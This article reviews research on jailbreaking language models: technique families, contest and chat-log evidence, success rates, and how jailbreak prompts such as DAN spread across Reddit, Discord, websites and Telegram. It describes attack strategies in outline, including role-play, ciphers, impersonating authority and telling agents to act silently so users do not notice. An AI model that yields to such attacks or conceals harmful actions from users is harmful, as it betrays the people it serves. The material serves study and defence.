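# How attackers choose among jailbreak techniques, and how attack knowledge spreads

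## What is a jailbreak technique, and how can attackers' choices be observed?

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets an AI model to do what its developer built safeguards to prevent. The word comes from mobile phones, where it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions. People began jailbreaking chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and have since developed dozens of techniques. Nobody has the time or money to try all of them on every model, so attackers have to choose. Their choices determine which weaknesses are discovered and which techniques spread. They also affect which techniques stop working, because developers patch the weaknesses they see attackers use.

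### Safeguards, and what counts as breaking them

Developers use several layers of safeguards against misuse. Before release, they train the model to refuse dangerous requests (refusal training). During a conversation, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen the user's messages and the model's replies, and block the exchange if either looks dangerous. Afterwards, developers search past use for patterns of misuse (account monitoring). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes all three safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. The model's classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the harmful ones.

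A refusal or a block stops one attempt, but if the developer closes the account, the attacker can make no further attempts with it.

Prompt injection, which is often confused with jailbreaking, is text that makes a model set aside the instructions of the developer or user it is working for. The attacker can type the text into the chat (direct injection) or plant it in a web page, email or document that the model later reads while working for somebody else (indirect injection). *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats injection and jailbreaking as separate steps of one attack. Injection puts the attacker's instructions in front of the model, and jailbreaking gets the model past its own refusal to carry them out. An injected instruction to do a routine task, such as forwarding a message, needs no jailbreak. An earlier paper, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and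 colleagues, 2023), lists prompt injection as one of the strategies inside jailbreak prompts, so counts of "injections" from 2023 and 2026 may not cover the same thing.

Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests and a narrow one for few, but the cut-off is a convention. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of four leading models by the safety organisation FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attacking models for the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies uses the term for a method that gets a user through a harmful process needing many exchanges with the model. Anthropic adds a category at the bottom of the scale, the minor jailbreak, which gets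 only as far as the safety margin.

The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after restoring access to Fable 5 scores a jailbreak's breadth separately from the effort of turning it into a working attack and from its "discoverability", meaning how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A narrow jailbreak that anybody can look up gets the maximum score for discoverability, and one that took specialists months to find gets zero even if it is universal.

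It can be hard to determine whether something was a serious jailbreak, so anyone who counts successful jailbreaks has to decide how to treat disputed cases. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described the severity as still contested.

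The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which an attack succeeds. These two rates can differ widely when each request is attempted several times. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 2% chance per attempt, that comes to 26% over 15 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from refusals and a model that has refused a text once will often refuse it again, but the two rates still differ. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that also runs jailbreaking contests, reports the chance of a break within one attempt for chemical and biological misuse, and within 15 for prompt injection. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the lowest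 and highest prompt injection rates as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, those figures would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attempt.

A success rate also needs a baseline, because models give some unsafe responses even without a jailbreak. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent eight models the same forbidden requests with and without a jailbreak. The models gave unsafe responses 11.08% of the time without a jailbreak and 18.65% of the time with one.

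An attacker's attempt budget is the number of tries they can make before cost, detection or a deadline stops them. It can be measured in messages, money or time. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Davies reports that his team broke one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later.

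### Text, family and target

The jailbreak an attacker used can be described by its text, its technique family or its target. The text is the exact wording, which anybody can copy character for character. The technique family is the idea behind the text, and the target is the model the attacker sends the text to. Someone who rewords a failed role-play prompt and then tries it on another company's model has changed the text and the target but kept the technique family.

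The distinction matters because developers can respond at one level and miss another. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public prompts to work poorly, because companies patch exact texts that circulate widely. So they took the mechanisms from published papers, code repositories and forums and wrote new versions. Their 67 building blocks combine into more than 100 million distinct texts, too many for anyone to consider individually. The choice of target can matter as much as the choice of mechanism or wording. Davies found that the latest models from some companies took about half an hour to break, while those from other companies took about five hours. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker whom one model refuses can try others.

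Most techniques belong to a handful of families:

- role-play, which gives the model a character or a story in which its rules supposedly don't apply
- instruction override, which tells the model outright to disregard its rules
- encoding, which disguises the request in a cipher, odd spelling, another language or an image
- splitting, which breaks a forbidden request into pieces that look harmless one at a time
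- gradual multi-turn steering, which starts with ordinary questions and edges towards the forbidden one
- automated search, in which a program generates variants, submits them and builds on whatever comes closest to working

According to Brodt and colleagues, instruction override came first, followed by role-play, then the strings found by automated search in 2023 that worked on several models, and then newer kinds of disguise and multi-turn steering. The best-known example of steering is Crescendo, which Microsoft described in 2024. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's finding that Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

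These families overlap. Automated search is a way of finding a text, and the text it finds may well be role-play. Attackers also combine families. In the scheme of Timm and colleagues, some building blocks carry the forbidden request, some support it (with a false claim of authority, for example), some disguise it, and some follow up after the model's first answer. A single prompt can do all of this, so a researcher who sorts prompts into families must either pick the main one or count the prompt several times. Maple and colleagues separate the mechanism of an attack from the harm it aims at, since the same role-play prompt can be used for weapons, fraud or hate speech.

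### Who attacks, and what they gain

Hobbyists jailbreak models for the output itself, for the puzzle, or for standing among other hobbyists. Most take part only briefly. Of the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found sharing jailbreak prompts in 2023, 632 shared just once, while 28 kept refining their prompts for over 100 days. A few hobbyists become famous, such as the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after it came out, according to SecurityWeek. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then to be minor. A claim like Pliny's can earn a jailbreaker a reputation whether or not Anthropic is right.

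Contest entrants compete for prizes and rankings. They need an answer that the judges accept, whether or not a criminal could use it. Gray Swan (2026) counts more than 23,000 people in its contest community.

Red-teamers attack models with permission in order to find weaknesses, and some earn a salary or a fee for it. Davies's team has reported attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and helped to fix them. Such a team values a broad jailbreak far more than a narrow one, and wants the developer to patch the jailbreaks it finds.

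A criminal wants usable output from a jailbreak that keeps working. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, describes a Russian-speaking actor called Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models, so the product depended on the jailbreak continuing to work. Armed groups are also interested in jailbreaks, though the evidence is thinner. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

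Automated systems gain nothing themselves, but they let their operators make far more attempts than a hobbyist could by hand. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a toolkit used an attacker model against two Anthropic models, with four families of attack and 7,826 harmful goals, and produced hundreds of thousands of attempts. A handful of such programs can therefore outweigh a whole community in any record that counts attempts.

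### Four kinds of evidence

Collections of posted prompts are the oldest source of evidence, and researchers have been sorting them into patterns since 2023. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks. To identify these, they relied mostly on labels that users had attached, such as a "Jailbreak" tag, and then checked by hand. The collection shows which account posted a prompt but not how many people used it, so a prompt that one person posted and ten thousand people pasted into ChatGPT appears once. One of the websites, JailbreakChat, stopped updating after May 2023, so a drop in posts there is weak evidence of how many people were still jailbreaking.

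Contest logs are the best source for success rates because they record failed attempts as well as successful ones. Gray Swan's logs contain 8.5 million conversations from 19 public challenges. However, the organisers choose the targets, forbidden behaviours and scoring, and entrants adapt to all of these. For example, entrants will spread their effort if a contest pays for each new behaviour broken, but will hurry if it pays only for the first break.

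Chat logs from an ordinary service include users' jailbreak attempts, and researchers can use them to identify both the attempts and the accounts that made them. But the logs don't label which messages were attacks, and a novelist's request for a villain's dialogue may look like a role-play jailbreak. Someone also has to read the model's reply to decide whether an attack worked. Companies hold the largest logs and seldom share them with outsiders, while public collections come from people who agreed to let researchers read their conversations.

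Threat reports from companies or outside investigators describe detected misuse and count cases or operators. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* (November 2026) covers Operation Snowball, in which one unidentified Chinese-speaking operator used a jailbreak prompt of 78,000 characters and targeted 14 companies. The operator's agent, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash, refused nothing in more than 70 sessions. This case gives a lot of detail about one attacker, but we can't tell from it how many others tried something similar and failed.

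Davies remarks that posts on Twitter make jailbreaking look easy and some company papers make it look hard. Part of the reason is that the posts and papers report on different requests. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. But reports on the same attackers can also disagree just because they count different units, as in the following invented month of attacks on one model.

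| Family | People using it | Texts posted online | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 400 | 40 | 1,200 | 24 |
| Encoding | 50 | 90 | 500 | 10 |
| Gradual multi-turn steering | 30 | 5 | 300 | 60 |
| Automated search | 3 | 0 | 9,000 | 45 |

Here 400 people paste in a well-known role-play prompt and give up after about three tries each. Fifty encoding enthusiasts like to publish their variations. Thirty people hold ten long conversations each, and one conversation in five succeeds. Three people leave a program running.

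Observers who each count correctly can still disagree about which technique is most popular. A researcher who collects posted prompts will report that it is encoding, with two thirds of the texts. The company, working from its logs, will say role-play if it counts accounts and automated search if it counts attempts. Anyone who keeps only the successful attacks will name gradual steering. A threat report might describe only one of the three people with a program. The results also depend on how an attempt is defined. The table counts a whole conversation as one attempt, but if the company counted messages instead, 300 steering conversations of ten messages each would become 3,000 attempts, and steering would move ahead of role-play.

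### Attacks that leave no trace

The largest gap in the data is jailbreaks that attackers keep secret, and more data of the same kinds would not fill it. Someone whose jailbreak still works has good reason not to post it or enter it in a contest. It may be in a company's chat logs, but someone has to recognise it there. Companies can only search logs of that size with automated systems, much like the ones the jailbreak has already got past, so they are likely to miss a jailbreak that works very well. An attacker who runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on a private computer leaves no company log. Such an attacker may not need a jailbreak either, since, as Davies points out, people who can alter the model directly can remove its guardrails.

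Threat reports give the closest view of hidden attacks, but they depend on luck. Operation Snowball came to light because Anna Pham, founder of the non-profit Malbear Labs, noticed a suspicious server during a routine check of an online threat database. By then the agent had reached millions of medical records. One such discovery isn't enough to estimate how many similar servers nobody has looked at.

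## Which techniques get the most effort, and from whom?

In early 2023, almost all the jailbreaks posted for ChatGPT asked it to pretend. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined 78 prompts from the website JailbreakChat and found that 76 (97.44%) used pretending, a category that covers role-play, fiction and supposed experiments. Fourteen prompts claimed special privileges, for instance by announcing that ChatGPT was in a developer mode. Five gave ChatGPT a distracting task, such as translating a text or predicting a program's output. The paper reports that 77.6% of prompts used only pretending. That figure is consistent with 59 of the 76 pretending prompts, which would be 75.6% of all 78.

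These percentages are shares of posted texts, so a prompt counts once however many people used it. One idea can also count several times, because the collection includes at least four versions of DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role-play prompt that casts ChatGPT as an AI without rules. Somebody who spent a week on translation tricks that never worked would have had nothing to post. Pretending dominated what people shared in those months, but we can't tell how much effort they put into other techniques.

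Liu and colleagues found that the most common technique, character role-play, wasn't the most successful. They combined every prompt with 40 questions and sent each combination five times to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for 31,200 queries in all. Character role-play, which appeared in 70 of the prompts, worked 87.4% of the time, compared with 93.3% for prompts that invoked a superior AI model and 69.0% for those that asked for a program's output. The gap between role-play and superior-model prompts is small, though, and only ten prompts invoked a superior model, nearly all of which also used pretending. All these rates overstate jailbreaking success, because two of the eight question categories covered topics that OpenAI didn't restrict.

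### Students and contest entrants

To see where effort goes, including into failed attempts, researchers have to record people at work. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) recorded 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, who each had two hours to attack Minerva, a small Italian language model. The researchers labelled all 1,364 conversations by hand, often with several techniques each. Role-play, fiction and similar framings were again the most common, but they appeared in 51.0% of conversations rather than nearly all. Instructions that set the model's goals against each other, such as telling it to disregard its rules, appeared in 46%, and encoding in 10%.

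The students' favourite family of techniques succeeded in 15.1% of conversations, slightly above the 13.6% average for all conversations. Planting false or gradually more harmful material in the conversation worked 17.2% of the time, but students tried it in only 15% of conversations. Ready-made strings that other researchers had found by automated search had the highest success rate, 23.5%, and students used them 51 times. The students were attacking one small model on assigned tasks, so these success rates don't apply to commercial systems.

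A much larger record comes from a public competition in indirect prompt injection that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The organisers built 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as email or a shop's ordering system, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled a single piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In nearly every scenario, the participant also had to make the agent's final reply keep the user from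 noticing.

Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action the organisers wanted, which made the task easier than a real attack. They could try a text on a model as often as they liked and then decide whether to submit it for judging. After the researchers removed duplicate texts aimed at the same model and scenario, they had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, or about one success per 31 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

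Participants could switch between models at any time and adapt for one model what had worked on another. But they didn't know which model was which, because the organisers gave the models false names that differed for each participant. The model that appeared first was effectively random. Most models ended up with between 130 and 160 attackers, largely because this design kept participants from choosing a model for its fame or its reputation for being weak. Attempts were spread less evenly. An equal split would have given each model about 20,900 attempts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got 19,600 and Claude Opus 4.5 got 12,000. Some participants may have switched away from Opus after their attacks kept failing, but these totals alone can't confirm that.

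The researchers used language models to describe and group the methods in the attempts, then checked the result by hand and settled on 27 strategies. The average attempt used about four. The table lists some of the strategies.

| Strategy | Attempts using it | Share of all attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing that the action is justified | 138,511 | 51% | 3.5% |
| Telling the agent to act silently | 119,485 | 44% | 3.0% |
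| Posing as the user or an authority | 111,270 | 41% | 3.4% |
| Hiding the instruction in ordinary content | 103,305 | 38% | 3.4% |
| Imitating a system prompt | 81,879 | 30% | 3.6% |
| Redefining words so the action sounds harmless | 34,273 | 13% | 1.9% |
| Encoding or obscuring the text | 24,829 | 9% | 3.4% |
| Planting fake reasoning steps | 13,878 | 5% | 4.3% |
| Simulation, game or fiction | 9,263 | 3% | 3.7% |
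| Emotional appeals | 1,152 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

(The paper labels these counts as submissions, but several exceed the total number of submissions, and together they match four strategies per attempt.)

Fiction appears in 3% of these attempts, but in most of the prompts on JailbreakChat three years earlier. This difference doesn't show that role-play became less popular. An instruction hidden in an email has to look as though it belongs there, and role-play would look out of place. The studies also use different categories. Liu and colleagues define "pretending" so broadly that it would probably include many of the false justifications and impersonations that Dziemian and colleagues counted separately.

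How often participants used a strategy was only loosely related to how often it succeeded. They redefined words in more than twice as many attempts as they planted fake reasoning, but with less than half the success rate. However, a strategy's success rate depends on the other strategies in the same attempt, who uses it, and the scenarios they use it in. Attempts succeeded less often in coding scenarios (2.5%) than in those with tool-using agents (4.8%), so a strategy used mostly on coding agents would look weak even if it was the best one for those scenarios.

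### Experienced red-teamers

Specialists seem to rely on ciphers more than the students or the contest entrants do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used a set of 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards through Anthropic's bug bounty programme or at the British and American government institutes. Nineteen disguise both the request and the reply with a cipher. The techniques in the other nine include role-play, prompt injection and strings from automated search.

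This is only a hint about expert practice. The researchers picked the 28 for variety and took some from academic papers, so 19 out of 28 doesn't measure the share of effort. They also needed jailbreaks that a fixed template could apply to any question, which ruled out conversations that the attacker adapts after each reply.

Still, classifiers could explain the difference. A cipher can hide both the request and the reply from a deployed model's classifiers, but Gray Swan's organisers asked companies to switch these off for the competition, so entrants had less to gain from encoding. Encoding had the lowest success rate of the seven families (9.4%) at Sapienza, where the target was a small model that may not have understood coded requests.

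### Measuring concentration

The effective number of families measures how unevenly attackers spread their effort. It equals 1/Σ*s*², where *s* is a family's share of the effort and the sum runs over all the families. Σ*s*² is the chance that two attempts picked at random belong to the same family. With four equally popular families, that chance is one in four and the effective number is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9, so effort is about as concentrated as if attackers divided it equally between two families.

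By this measure, the prompts that Liu and colleagues collected have an effective number of about 2.7 out of 10 patterns. The effective number is about 4.8 out of 7 families for the Sapienza conversations and about 14 out of 27 strategies for the Gray Swan attempts. In all three datasets, one prompt or attempt can have several labels, so these figures are based on shares of labels rather than of attempts.

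The results also depend on how finely researchers divide the techniques. Sorting the same prompts from Liu and colleagues into their three broad types instead of ten patterns lowers the effective number to 1.5, so comparing the three datasets is risky. The measure is more useful for following one population over time with fixed categories, but it can still miss a change because it doesn't identify the leading family. If role-play fell from 70% of attackers to 10% while encoding rose from 10% to 70%, the effective number would stay at 1.9.

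In the Gray Swan competition, the 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, averaging nearly 4,800 each, against about 80 for each of the other 414. If everyone within each group had been equally active, the same formula would give an effective number of about 64 participants out of 464. The real figure must be lower, because activity surely varied within the groups. So the strategy mix in the table above mostly reflects the habits of a few dozen people. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a participant who sticks to one strategy for many attempts can distort the distribution, and they didn't correct for this.

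### Successes kept pace with attempts

In the competition, the total number of successes against each model grew roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. If attackers were using up a model's weaknesses, we would expect successes to become rarer over time. A few models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a steeper stretch somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. The researchers think this may mark the discovery of an effective strategy that participants then reused.

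The straight lines are good evidence that participants didn't run out of ways to jailbreak these models after thousands of attempts, but much weaker evidence about whether a given technique has diminishing returns, because each line combines all techniques. Suppose participants succeed with 4% of their attempts using one technique, see the rate fall to 1%, and switch to another that succeeds 4% of the time. If they switch quickly, the combined line stays nearly straight even though the first technique now works less often. Similarly, if unsuccessful participants drop out, the overall success rate can hold steady while it falls for everyone who stays.

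The success counts also include near-duplicates. The researchers removed only identical texts, so an attacker who changed a few words and broke the same model in the same scenario scored again. Attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 at least once in every scenario those models faced, and once they had done so, every further success was a repeat. If we counted only the first break in each scenario, the curves for both models would eventually go flat. For a developer who wants to learn about new weaknesses, returns could be diminishing even while the line for total successes stays straight.

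The rate may also have stayed up because the contest's second main wave brought new scenarios and companies' filters were off. An attacker on a commercial service may face filters and lose accounts, and either could make the rate fall.

### Why some techniques get more effort

Liu and colleagues say attackers use pretending because it is easy. An attacker only has to change the setting of a question, which anyone who can tell a story can do. A translation attack requires knowing two languages, and a fake privileged mode requires some idea of what such a mode is on a computer. Liu and colleagues inferred this from the prompts and didn't ask the people who wrote them.

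Chat logs partly support this view. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, drew about 104,000 conversations from six public collections that hold more than 2 million. They compared jailbreaks with normal conversations on a dozen measures, such as length, variety of vocabulary and readability. Nearly all the differences were negligible, though successful jailbreaks were a little longer. Most people who succeeded apparently used ordinary language.

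But Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak when software rated both the user's words and the model's reply as toxic. By that measure, a user who swore at a chatbot and got a rude answer would count, while someone who politely obtained weapons instructions through role-play, or sent the request in cipher, could easily be classed as having a normal conversation. The method therefore tends to miss elaborate attacks, which would count against the finding. The study also didn't sort conversations by technique, so it doesn't show whether role-play is as common in use as it was on JailbreakChat.

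Familiarity matters too, according to attackers themselves. For *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The researchers grouped the 35 techniques that interviewees described into 12 strategies, but deliberately didn't count how many people used each. Many interviewees took ideas from one another's posts, and one compared the process to improvised comedy, in which everybody keeps reworking the same idea. Even professional red-teamers built their toolkits from what they saw on Twitter.

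Most of the interviewees had no organised record of what they had tried, and several thought they should have one. They relied on intuition and experience, and one spoke of making "snap judgments about what techniques will work". People who choose from memory will tend to go back to techniques they have used or seen recently, whether or not those have the best success rate. There were exceptions, including one interviewee who made a grid of 10 or 20 types of attack against sensitive topics to cover every combination.

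Popular techniques can stay in use for a long time this way. The Sapienza students still used DAN prompts in 22 conversations, more than two years after DAN became famous. The prompts worked in seven of them, so DAN was still worth trying against that model.

Rules can directly steer effort. Because nearly every Gray Swan scenario required the attack to stay hidden from the user, 44% of attempts told the agent to keep quiet about what it was doing. That strategy had one of the lower success rates in the table, but participants couldn't drop it because judges would normally fail an attack that the agent revealed. Without the rule, they would presumably have spent less effort on concealment. Bounty programmes shape effort similarly when they pay only for certain kinds of jailbreak.

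Outside contests, many attackers aren't trying to maximise success. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models for fun or out of curiosity, and some wanted attention on social media or a job in the field. One asked for a fight scene and instead got a story in which the two characters discussed their feelings and hugged, which he found more entertaining. Most of the non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. With no prize at stake, an amusing technique can be a better choice than an effective one. None of these people said they wanted to do harm, so we can't infer from the interviews how criminals choose techniques.

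The influence of skill is the hardest to determine. Inie and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 92 people in which users without special training jailbroke models, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. Individual participants also made a difference in the Gray Swan competition, where one person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical successes. Those attacks used a fake simulation and worked in 21 scenarios.

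The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes. If the two counts cover roughly the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everybody else, and their lead came from making some 60 times as many attempts per person. Skill may still explain their lead, since people who are good at something tend to keep doing it, and the most active participants may have tried harder targets.

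## How do jailbreaks spread from one community to another?

Jailbreaks spread as texts, ideas and packaged tools, and what the recipient needs depends on the form. Anyone can paste in a text, but someone who doesn't understand why it works will struggle to repair it after the developer blocks it. Someone who picks up only the idea, such as posing as a security auditor, has to write a new version and adjust it after each refusal. This takes some practice, but often only ordinary writing skills. Someone who buys a packaged tool, such as a paid chatbot with a built-in jailbreak, needs only money and a seller, who handles the repairs. But the buyer may never see the jailbreak, in which case they can't teach it to anyone else.

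### Copied texts in 2023

Texts are the easiest form to trace, because researchers can match copies by their wording. The most detailed study is by Shen and colleagues, who collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Their 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join through an invitation link), three websites that host prompts, and two public datasets. Of the 1,405 jailbreaks they found, 425 came from Reddit, 469 from Discord, 509 from the websites and two from the datasets. They chose the Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and keeping the six of the 20 largest results that had channels for collecting prompts, so they would have missed small private groups.

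The researchers then grouped the jailbreaks by wording. They compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity score was above 0.5. On the usual scale, where 1 means identical, a score of 0.5 means that someone would have to edit about half the characters of the longer text. Using a standard algorithm, the researchers found 131 clusters with many links inside and few links to other prompts. The paper calls these clusters "communities", though they group similar texts rather than people.

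A cluster can therefore include heavily edited versions of a prompt. But if somebody read a role-play prompt on Reddit and wrote a completely new one based on the same idea, the new prompt would probably land in a different cluster, so the method mostly misses the spread of ideas.

The researchers tracked the spread by recording when each cluster first appeared on each platform. The oldest cluster, which contains the original DAN prompt and near copies of it, appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants began to appear on other Reddit forums and on Discord on 9 February. Clusters generally appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later.

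These dates show the order in which prompts appeared, but not the route they took. Many early jailbreakers picked up ideas on Twitter, which the researchers didn't search directly, so a Reddit user and a website user may both have copied a prompt from there. Somebody may also have posted the prompt earlier on a server outside the six. The 23 days are therefore the average gap between first sightings, and the prompts may have taken more or less time to travel.

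Most texts hardly spread. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones appeared in seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and adapt a prompt once it has proved effective, and that other prompts soon disappear. The comments under the posts partly support this, since they were often about whether the prompt worked. But a cluster of 30 prompts has more chances than a cluster of two to appear in many places and over a long period, so some of this difference would appear even if every prompt were equally effective.

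A small number of people did much of the upkeep. The 28 accounts that kept refining prompts for over 100 days shared nine each on average, or about 250 in total. If none overlap, 3.5% of the accounts produced nearly a fifth of the collection. The most prolific account shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. Its owner joined discussions of strategy and quickly adapted prompts to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Someone like this can bring a prompt from one group to another and, unlike most people who paste it in, fix it when it stops working.

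Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. However, the researchers tested them on March 2023 versions of the models. Many prompts stopped working on the live ChatGPT after OpenAI's later updates, and the oldest of these five may have stopped working long before anyone took it down.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues tried the most effective prompts on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, and 47.7% of attempts succeeded. Changing 5% of the words raised the success rate to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. OpenAI had apparently made the model better at refusing the exact texts, but the ideas behind them still worked, so anyone able to reword a paragraph could regain most of the lost success.

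Discord and Reddit together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September onwards websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute this shift to sites such as FlowGPT, where people could publish a jailbreak together with a model to run it on, while Reddit and Discord users increasingly just promoted what those sites hosted. Two of the larger clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, so by late 2023 a jailbreak no longer had to pass through Reddit or Discord first. Visitors to such a site could run a jailbreak without copying it, so these listings were an early form of the packaged tool.

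### A jailbreak that its users kept quiet

One cluster of prompts, which the researchers named "Anarchy", spread much more slowly than the others. These prompts pushed the model towards unethical answers. They first appeared on Discord in early April 2023 and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found comments on Discord in which users explicitly asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

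Shen and colleagues say only that the delay may have been intentional. We can't tell how many people would have reposted the prompts if nobody had objected, and this is only one cluster, with 22 accounts. Still, the group's members seem to have kept quiet for more than three months after being asked to, even though the group had no way to enforce the request.

The case also shows a problem with the 23-day average, which includes only prompts that eventually reached a second platform. If the Discord users had kept Anarchy to themselves for good, it would not have counted toward the average, and if they had used a server outside the six, it wouldn't be in the data at all. The average therefore describes prompts that leaked or that people were happy to share, and the typical delay must be longer for prompts that users want to hide.

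### Where jailbreakers meet in 2026

More recent research describes a larger set of platforms, each with its own role. Open Measures, a company that monitors fringe online communities, studied where jailbreakers and other attackers gather, and its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios described the results in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. He says people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and advertise on X (formerly Twitter), often with links to Discord servers.

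IT Brew's article gives no counts for any of these roles. Aliapoulios calls his view of X "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". His descriptions of the other three platforms may rest on firmer evidence, but without figures they are best treated as a close observer's impressions.

Other research counts related activities rather than the spread of jailbreaks. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* found 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram in October, compared with about 10,000 on Reddit and fewer still on Discord and 4chan. This fits the idea that Telegram is the marketplace, but the advertisements cover AI services in general. Telegram's total had also more than doubled in a month, which suggests that programs were reposting advertisements in bulk. Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* reports a fourfold rise in keyword matches in certain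 Telegram channels between 2025 and 2026, but those channels belong to brokers of stolen accounts.

We can't tell from the two studies whether jailbreakers have moved from Reddit to 4chan and Telegram since 2023, because Shen and colleagues didn't collect anything from 4chan or Telegram. Jailbreakers may have been active there all along. Discord is the only platform that both studies cover, and people used it to develop prompts in both periods.

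Some evidence suggests that Reddit has become less important. In December 2025, the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit had banned a forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT, that X had written a ban on jailbreaking into its terms, and that GitHub was removing collections of code. The site also reported that users of the banned forum were moving to Discord. PiunikaWeb is a minor outlet, and the article doesn't give the number of people who moved. If many did, researchers will find it harder to follow the spread of jailbreaks, because they have to join a Discord server to read it, whereas anyone can search a public Reddit forum.

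News of a new model spreads quickly. According to the *Flash Report* from the security company ZeroFox, a Russian-speaking user announced the release of Claude Fable 5 on a dark web forum in June 2026, one day after it came out. ZeroFox also found people discussing alleged jailbreaks of the new model, and others offering jailbreaks for older Claude models on a Telegram channel. Jailbreaks that people discuss or advertise may not work.

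### Do malicious users copy public jailbreaks?

Most of the attackers Google caught trying to jailbreak its Gemini models in 2024 apparently reused publicly available prompts. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which concentrates on government-backed hackers and propaganda groups, describes the attempts in a section heading as "basic and based on publicly available prompts". TechTarget dates the research behind the report to 2024. Android Authority summarised most of the attempts as low-effort reuse of strategies that other people had posted.

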